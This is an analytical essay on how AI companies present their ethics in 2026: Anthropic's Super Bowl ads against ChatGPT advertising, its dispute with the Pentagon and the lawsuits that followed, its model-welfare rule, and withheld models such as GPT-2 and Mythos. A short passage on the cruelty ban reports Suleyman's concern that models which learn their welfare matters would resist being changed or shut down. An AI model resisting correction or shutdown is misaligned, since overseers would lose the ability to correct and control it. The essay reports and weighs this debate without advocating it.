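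On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced the plan that Anthropic would attack. It said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test advertisements in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. More expensive subscriptions would have none. Prof G Media, the marketing professor Scott Galloway's company, noted that Altman had once called advertising "a last resort". OpenAI was not the first to take this step. According to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026), Microsoft had supported advertisements in its chatbot since 2023, and Google had been testing them in AI Mode since May 2025.

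In each of Anthropic's films an actor plays the chatbot, speaking in its helpful, slightly stilted manner. Carroll (2026), in *Anthropic is going after ChatGPT in a buzzy new ad campaign*, describes all four:

- A man asks a therapist how to talk to his mother. After some bland advice, the therapist recommends a dating site for younger men seeking older women.
- A student asks a teacher about an essay and hears about discounts on jewellery.
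- A woman describes her business idea to a mentor, who suggests a payday loan.
- A short, skinny man asks a trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer tries to sell him insoles that would make him an inch taller.

The films open with a single word, such as "Betrayal" or "Deception", and the online versions close with "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." According to Creative Salon's *How Mother's Claude campaign won the Super Bowl*, the therapist appeared in a 60-second spot before kick-off and the trainer in a 30-second spot during the game. The in-game spot ended with a gentler line, which called conversations with AI the wrong place for ads. The Verge's *Anthropic’s Super Bowl ad has a change* (2026) noted that this line was less directly about OpenAI, whose chief executive had complained that week. Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* (2026) reported that Anthropic had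 always planned to use two different lines.

Daniela Amodei told *Good Morning America* that the advertisement was not about OpenAI or "any other company other than us". This is hard to believe, because the gym film parodied an OpenAI commercial about pull-ups, and the agency, Mother, said in its prize entry that it based the dialogue on experiments with a competitor's model.

### What the promise costs

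Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, the blog post that accompanied the films, makes a more careful argument. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore causes such as stress and habits, while one with advertising would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even advertisements outside the answer would reward a company for keeping people talking, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also warned that advertising tends to spread through a product once managers have revenue targets.

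Anthropic gave up very little money by keeping Claude ad-free. It earned most of its revenue from businesses and subscribers, and Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) reported that its Claude Code and Cowork products had already brought in at least $1 billion. OpenAI's later results give a rough idea of what advertising might have added. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), by the end of August ChatGPT's advertisements were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so that was less than $1 per user. At that rate, a chatbot with 50 million weekly users would earn under $50 million a year, which is less than 1% of the $7 billion annual rate that Anthropic's revenue had reached by October 2025.

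Anthropic also left itself room to change the policy, writing that it would be open about its reasons if it needed to "revisit this approach". Forrester expects Anthropic to revisit it, because running models is expensive and many companies have attracted users with an ad-free service and added advertisements later. Breaking the promise would still be embarrassing, because customers would notice an advertisement in Claude, whereas few noticed when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development.

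### Were the films dishonest?

Altman wrote on X that the films were funny but "clearly dishonest", and that OpenAI's most important advertising principle ruled out exactly what they showed (Field, 2026, *Sam Altman responds to Anthropic’s ‘funny’ Super Bowl ads*). Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, told Marketing Brew that the films were "effective" and "funny" but "untrue".

The table compares the films with the rules OpenAI published in January and February and with what it has done since.

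| | Anthropic's films | OpenAI's rules in early 2026 | ChatGPT's advertisements since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | In the middle of the advice | Below the answer | OpenAI has also tested them during the wait for an answer |
| Labelling | None; one voice gives both the advice and the pitch | Clear label, separate from the answer | The same, according to OpenAI |
| Effect on the answer | The advice turns into a pitch | None | None, according to OpenAI |
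| Sensitive subjects | A therapy session and a man's worries about his body | No advertisements near health, mental health or politics | OpenAI has accepted some health and finance advertisers |
| Information used | What the person has just confided | The current topic, past chats and past responses to advertisements | The current conversation and, in some countries and settings, wider use of ChatGPT |

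Altman was right about the format of OpenAI's advertisements. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence answers, and its later announcements describe nothing like the therapist in Anthropic's films who breaks off to recommend a dating site. Viewers could not compare the films with OpenAI's actual advertisements, because OpenAI began its test on 9 February, the day after the game. Anthropic had discussed advertisements inside and outside the answer separately in its own blog post and conceded that some designs were better than others, but its films showed only the worst one.

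However, that design had some basis in reporting. PPC Land cites a December 2025 report by The Information that OpenAI employees had considered favoring sponsored information in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's published principles rejected the idea a month later.

The films were closer to the truth about the use of private conversations. OpenAI's January announcement described advertisements chosen from the current conversation. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that by the launch the company was also using people's past chats, although users could turn this off and advertisers never saw the chats. In August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a narrower system that used only the current topic, which fits OpenAI's statement that the practice varies by country and settings. In October, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's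 LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported that OpenAI uses a custom language model to work out what a person wants over several turns of conversation. This resembles the way the actors in the films use a conversation to find something to sell, even if the model does not change the answer.

Anthropic's prediction that advertising would spread has also held up fairly well. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) counts four changes to OpenAI's rules between March and August. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its original rule, because accepting a health advertiser is different from showing its advertisement beside a conversation about illness. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI confirmed a test of advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request. OpenAI has said that it will look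 for "more native" ways for businesses to reach users.

The films were therefore misleading as a description of ChatGPT in February, but they work better as a warning about incentives. The Decoder's *Altman claims ChatGPT has more users in Texas alone than Claude* defended them on those grounds, citing Altman's own 2023 warning that AI would become superhumanly persuasive well before it became generally intelligent. Galloway allowed that Altman's correction might be true but said that "no one cares."

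The campaign also differs from the two-sided messages that advertising researchers have studied, because Anthropic admitted no fault in Claude. It warned of a harm that its competitors might cause and that its own business gave it little temptation to cause, so viewers had less reason to treat the warning as a sign of honesty.

### Praise, downloads and public opinion

Marketing experts mostly praised the campaign. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam*, quotes the columnist Mark Ritson, who called it "the first piece of effective brand strategy the AI category has produced". Galloway compared it to Apple's 1984 commercial against IBM. He thought it worked because many people tell chatbots things they would tell a therapist, and he thought Altman's long reply had made a small competitor look important. In June, two of the films won the Film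 Grand Prix at Cannes. The jury president likened the campaign to "corporate aikido", according to shots' *Cannes Lions 2026* (2026).

Matt Seitz, who directs an AI centre at the University of Wisconsin, was sceptical. In the Wisconsin School of Business's *The Real Super Bowl Showdown* (2026), he asked whether attacking a competitor suited a company that had been trying to look responsible and wanted corporate customers. His colleague Neeraj Arora answered that people remember negative advertising, as politicians know.

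Claude gained users. Ariel (2026), in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, estimated that daily downloads rose from 62,000 before the campaign to 225,000 on 17 February. But the following estimates from Ariel and from Particle.news' *Super Bowl Ads Propel Claude Into App Store Top 10* show that the size of the effect depends heavily on the starting point.

| What changed | Compared with | Increase |
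|---|---|---|
| Downloads of Claude in the week from 8 February | A week in mid-January | 211% |
| US downloads from Sunday to Tuesday | The previous three days | 32% |
| Daily users | Before the game | About 11% |
| Visits to Claude's website | Before the game | 6.5% |

The 211% figure probably overstates the campaign's effect, because Anthropic also released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the week before the game. The 32% figure probably understates it, because the films had been circulating online for days before the broadcast. Downloads of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity fell slightly or moderately during Ariel's comparison period, so a general rush to chatbots does not explain Claude's rise. Claude also started from a low base. Ariel expected it to have about 5 million downloads in February, compared with ChatGPT's 56 million in January.

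*Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before the ads, then rose into the top ten and stayed there. It reached first place only at the end of the month, after Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon.

Ordinary viewers were less impressed than the Cannes jury. Adpulp quoted an analyst at iSpot, which tests commercials, as saying that the films did not do well with the general population, who found the message and execution confusing. According to Particle.news, both the films and OpenAI's commercial finished near the bottom of *USA Today*'s viewer ranking. Viewers who had not heard about OpenAI's plans would have had trouble understanding the joke.

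The measures of trust come from social media, where people who follow AI are heavily overrepresented. Pulsar's *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells such research, found that the positive share of discussion about trust in Claude rose from 12.8% to 45.5%, while ChatGPT's fell from 25.3% to 16.7%. About 64% of the audience discussing Claude came from technology and business, and Pulsar found no new kinds of people joining the discussion. A major ChatGPT outage in the same period also annoyed users. PeakMetrics, another analytics company, found no difference in sentiment, with about 15% of mentions on X positive and 3.5% negative for each brand.

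These results suggest that the campaign mainly persuaded people who already knew the companies. It did not turn the public against advertising in chatbots. In Forrester's poll of 409 users, taken around the time of the game, 83% said they would keep using free versions with advertisements, and only 6% expected to pay to avoid them. The sample was not representative, but ChatGPT's later growth is consistent with these answers.

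Galloway predicted that Anthropic would be worth more than OpenAI within a year, and by June it was. The advertisements could have had only a small direct effect on this, since Ariel estimated Claude's mobile revenue at about $11 million for February, a tiny part of Anthropic's income.

### OpenAI's case for access

In his reply on X, Altman quickly moved from the ads' accuracy to fairness. He said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", whereas OpenAI had to bring AI to billions who could not pay for a subscription. He claimed that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the entire United States.

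OpenAI's argument predates its advertisements, since its founders said in 2015 that they wanted AI to be widely and evenly distributed. Advertising is also a proven way to pay for free services, as Anthropic acknowledged in its blog post. Altman's description was unfair because Claude has a free version too, but Anthropic has to limit free use unless subscribers and businesses cover the cost. OpenAI lets free users turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages a day, which makes it unusually clear what users get in return for seeing them.

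The same policy gave OpenAI a billion-dollar advertising business within 200 days. OpenAI's ethical argument was therefore as convenient as Anthropic's, and each company's principle favoured its existing customers.

Altman then accused Anthropic of wanting to control what people do with AI. He complained that it blocked companies it disliked, including OpenAI, from its coding product, and warned that "one authoritarian company" could not make AI safe by itself. Rouch made the same point in a post quoted by Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026): "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." OpenAI's own Super Bowl commercial was about people building things, and its president, Greg Brockman, shared a colleague's post that contrasted OpenAI's hopeful view of AI with Anthropic's negative one. In the spring, Altman also accused Anthropic of "fear-based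 marketing".

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has made human control his main theme. In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he promised very capable AI that would stay within limits and serve people. He later said that Microsoft would stop developing any system that threatened to escape human control. Microsoft has not yet had to keep this promise, which resembles Anthropic's original promise to pause. The company also profits from labs whose views Suleyman rejects. It sells Claude to its customers and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

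Meta used to present openness as the ethical choice. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg argued that models anyone can download are safer because more people can inspect them and no single company controls them. He also said that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost Meta less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The danger of releasing powerful models is a good reason for that caution, but he expressed it while Meta was spending heavily to catch up with the leading labs.

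Musk presents xAI as candid, saying that its chatbot, Grok, seeks the truth and will discuss what other chatbots avoid. In July 2025, after xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok posted praise of Hitler, and the company apologised. Musk can also be candid about his products' weaknesses. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported his verdict on a model he had yet to release. He added that the next one would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. This is a textbook two-sided message, and it carried little risk because customers would soon have discovered the weakness themselves.

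### The ban on cruelty towards models

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) explains that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake.

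Anthropic's concern for the welfare of AI models began well before its share offering of November 2026. It had hired a researcher to study the subject by 2024, and in 2025 it gave some of its models the ability to end abusive conversations. A cynic could still see the ban as advertising, because it suggests that Claude is so advanced that it might suffer, and it costs the company almost nothing, since few paying customers want to abuse a chatbot for hours. But the ban also invites ridicule, which a company trying to reassure investors would normally avoid.

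Suleyman argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026), he made another objection that would matter even if AI systems were conscious. He said models that learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control, because they will have a reason to resist being changed or shut down.

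This is a serious concern, and researchers could test it by training similar models with and without such material and comparing how they respond to shutdown. It is a stronger objection to what Anthropic teaches its models than to a rule about how customers treat them. Suleyman was using a safety warning against the lab best known for such warnings, and his position also suits Microsoft, which sells AI as an office tool and would face awkward questions if its customers came to think the tool had interests.

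### The argument over human control

On 25 November, six days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios' *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

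Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is a partial answer to the charge. Letting a car brake for a pedestrian hands it a life-critical decision, but few people would call that giving up free will. But many important uses of AI fall in between. A system that decides who receives a loan or a hospital bed is completing a task, but it also has power over people. A government could hand over a great deal of authority one task at a time.

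The Axios report is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders say one thing in public and another in private, because it describes the opinions of some employees rather than a company plan. Staff who expect AI to become wiser than people may also believe that it should stay under human control until someone can prove that it is wiser.

Altman's and Wang's statements are no better evidence of sincerity. Almost every voter agrees that people should stay in charge, and neither man had to give up a product to say so. Suleyman had been making the same case for a year, so he is less likely to have been opportunistic. A company takes a greater risk when it tells a paying customer which decisions it will not let its models make, as Anthropic had done with the Pentagon in February.

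## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any legal purpose. Anthropic refused, knowing the government had threatened much more than the loss of a contract. The refusal also brought the company customers and praise, so it is a real case of the problem from the earlier signalling example, where publicity made refusing a contract less informative.

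### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, which was mostly undisputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

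The military's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, used the terms "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. He gave a different reason for each limit. He thought mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values even where the law, which had not caught up with AI, allowed it. For example, the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant,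 and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be necessary, and he offered to help the Pentagon research them. A more reliable model could therefore remove most of his objection to the weapons, but not his objection to the surveillance.

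### The ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

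Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners and other agencies from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

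The Pentagon denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a post quoted by DW that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disagreed about who would decide what those words covered. If the Pentagon bought location data on millions of Americans and had Claude analyse it, its lawyers might call that a lawful use, while Anthropic would call it mass surveillance. The Pentagon sent new wording the night before Amodei's statement, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

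Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and told companies that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

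Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote a four-page memo to justify the label. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also accused the company of using the negotiations for its "own public relations", which is close to the charge that its safety messaging is marketing. Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

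### The lawsuits

Hegseth had based the label on two laws, and challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March.

In California, Lin (2026), the federal judge in the case, suspended the government's measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. According to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the government then removed the labels covered by that case. On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, finding that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public. By then the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude, and had conceded that the technology was no riskier than other opaque AI models.

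The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other law. In April it refused to suspend the label, after weighing the financial harm to one company against interfering with military supplies during a war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one.

The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk has to involve hostile intent. The law covers people who "manipulate" a system to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The majority thought these words required no bad motive, and considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson replied that Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned that the majority's reading could lead to an ordinary licence restriction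 being treated as a security threat.

The California ruling remained in effect after the September decision, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The government therefore cannot enforce Trump's general ban or Hegseth's order to contractors, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not yet responded on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so.

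### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a post quoted in *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Altman said the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence that humans be responsible for the use of force. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* added a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claimed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

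Yet the contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", which is almost exactly what Anthropic had refused. It barred the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, so this limit was weaker than the one in Anthropic's terms.

OpenAI had a better argument about enforcement. It would run its models only in the cloud, keep them off devices in the field, and use its own software to detect forbidden uses. Anthropic had no such way of checking what the military did. But if the contract permitted an activity, OpenAI would have little right to stop it even after detecting it. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to staff that later leaked.

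OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak said the company's agreement with the Pentagon did not permit bulk analysis of Americans' location, browsing or financial data bought from brokers. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* countered that the US government has a long record of stretching what counts as legal surveillance. OpenAI and the Pentagon soon agreed on new wording that barred the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Altman admitted the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

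OpenAI took the Pentagon's business but also defended Anthropic. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a risk and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. Some of OpenAI's users and staff objected to the deal. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February compared with the day before. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned a week later, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. The user boycott did little lasting damage, since ChatGPT kept growing.

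### What Anthropic lost and gained

The table lists the main costs and benefits for Anthropic. The first two rows show what it risked and the others what followed.

| Effect on Anthropic | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement at risk | Awarded July 2025 | Up to $200 million over two years |
| Total revenue at risk if the whole ban had stood | 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars", by Anthropic's estimate |
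| Worried enquiries from business customers | After the label | More than 100 companies |
| Partner that switched to a rival model for one federal contract | Before the injunction of 26 March | Its whole annual contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars |
| Classified military work | Pentagon's plan for October 2026 | All of it |
| US downloads of Claude, by Sensor Tower's estimate | 28 February | Up 51% in a day |
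| Claude's rank in Apple's App Store | End of February | First |
| Paying subscribers, according to Anthropic | January to early March | More than doubled |

Part of the rise in subscribers came before the refusal, when Claude was already gaining users after the Super Bowl advertisements. The effect on Anthropic's reputation is harder to measure, but the court docket gives some indication. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The employees' support suggests that Anthropic had gained goodwill among the people it most wants to hire, though that may not lead them to join.

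Publicity from the refusal could have made up for the loss of the Pentagon agreement, if Anthropic had stood to lose nothing else. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2025. If the dispute permanently doubled Claude's monthly mobile revenue from an estimated $11 million in February, the gain would be $132 million a year.

Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon's partners two days before Amodei refused. If Anthropic's leaders saw a one-in-five chance of losing $2 billion, the expected loss would be $400 million, about three times the gain from the apps. The probability is invented, and the claim of multiple billions comes from Anthropic, which had a reason to give the court a large figure. The leaders may also have expected a judge to rule in their favor. Even so, the potential loss was much greater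 than the value of the contract, and an insincere company would have had good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

Most of the threatened loss never happened. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. The judge attributed this to her injunction, which had restored the earlier situation within a month. But the injunction did not protect Anthropic completely. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was still moving its classified work to other suppliers in September.

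### Did Anthropic refuse for the publicity?

Any gains Anthropic made by refusing could have motivated the refusal only if the people deciding expected them. Evidence that Anthropic refused for the publicity would ideally date from before 26 February. Examples would be forecasts of new subscribers, plans to leak the negotiations, or a private offer to give up the limits in return for wording that only looked strict.

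The court record contains some evidence that Anthropic was sincere. The two limits were in the military's terms from the start. In emails to Michael beginning in December, Amodei gave much the same reasons he later gave the public, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the private talks as consistently respectful.

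Michael's accusation about public relations does have some basis. Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons in an essay in January and in a newspaper interview on 12 February. Unnamed people were also telling journalists about the talks, but the order does not identify which side they came from. Hegseth was also publicly attacking AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". The judge ruled that the government could not punish Anthropic for its public statements, and she did not have to decide whether Anthropic hoped to benefit from them.

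By late February Anthropic also had a selfish reason to refuse. It had spent years presenting itself as the careful lab and had just paid for Super Bowl advertisements that mocked its rivals' ethics. Giving in to a public ultimatum would have embarrassed it in front of customers and staff, so even an insincere company with the same reputation might have refused. The refusals in autumn 2025 are therefore better evidence of sincerity than the famous one in February. Few outsiders would have known if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms in the autumn.

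In the leaked message, Amodei told staff that the public saw Anthropic as the heroes and that Claude had reached second place in the App Store. He clearly enjoyed the publicity, but he wrote the message after the decision, so it doesn't show that he had counted on the publicity.

### A veto over the military?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Unlike the president and members of Congress, Amodei was not elected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to letting a supplier that the military relies on keep control over lawful uses of its product.

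The government's most useful evidence for this view was Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander would not want to wait for the company's permission during an attack.

A company that declines a sale doesn't overrule a government that can buy the same thing elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year earlier. This argument is weaker if Claude is much better than the alternatives or if replacing it takes months, as it did on classified systems. The supplier then has real power for a while, even if it never meant to use it. But the Pentagon could have addressed that dependence by ending the contract and planning an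 orderly replacement. Its need for a dependable supplier doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work such as accounting.

People who oppose military AI can make nearly the opposite criticism, that Anthropic refused very little. In his statement, Amodei boasted that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the appeals court as saying that the Pentagon had used Claude in connection with various military operations. When an Anthropic executive's question about one operation caused alarm, Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's part in it. Anthropic kept negotiating after the ban, and by April it was discussing its new Mythos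 model with the White House, which gave it a chance to regain favour. People who downloaded Claude to protest against military AI were supporting a company that still wanted to supply the military.

That record makes Anthropic look less like a conscientious objector, which it never claimed to be. It also makes the refusal stronger evidence of sincerity, because a lab with no military business would have given up nothing by turning the Pentagon down. That evidence applies to the two limits, not to Anthropic's other promises. The company dropped one of those, its commitment to pause development, on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum.

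## Models described as too dangerous to release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

A lab that withholds a model because of its dangers gives up sales, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but it also tells customers, investors and recruits that it has built something unusually powerful. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a model that wrote text. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding software flaws. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement.

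### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, often for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published its research and a small version of the model but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) quotes this explanation along with OpenAI's admission that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

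OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with size measured by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of the text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
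| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Outside researchers used the nine months to study how people might misuse the model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

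OpenAI said it was more willing to release the full model because its output was only slightly more credible than that of the next-largest version. But the same figures suggest that most of GPT-2's ability to deceive readers was already public by August, and much of it by May. In August OpenAI also said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released larger models.

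### The argument over GPT-2

Many academic AI researchers said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract media attention. They had a point about the technology, since GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model the same team had published months earlier. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replied that ordinary people were stunned by GPT-2, and that few had taken the danger of automated disinformation seriously until they saw what the model could do.

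Howard also estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000. Ten rented servers, each with eight suitable chips and costing $7.34 an hour, could train the model in a month for about $53,000, and he roughly doubled that to allow for trial and error. A copy was therefore too expensive for a hobbyist but easily affordable for a government that wanted to disrupt an election. Withholding the model would give the public at least a couple of months to prepare, but it would also keep the model from small organisations that might work on defences. Howard concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

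Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He mainly feared astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, because GPT-2 could write endless short comments that all looked different. He also thought critics were underrating the model. One test of predicting the next word in a long passage measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is still choosing between. GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with 99 for the previous best system and about 1 or 2 for people.

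Zelikman expected others to replicate GPT-2 within a few months even if OpenAI withheld it. He thought the main benefit of withholding it was that researchers could practise making such decisions on a fairly harmless model before they had to make them about a dangerous one. This is a better defence of the decision than the fear of immediate misuse. Nine months of observation did little to support that fear, although fake comments are hard to trace to the model that generated them.

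The evidence that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a publicity stunt is also weak. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, and a company trying to impress people would have had little reason to express so much doubt about its decision. But OpenAI did need money. It created its capped-profit company that year, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The attention probably helped with fundraising, but that does not show that OpenAI withheld the model to get attention.

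### What Anthropic said about Mythos

The public first heard of Mythos through a data leak that Fortune reported in March 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that AI models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

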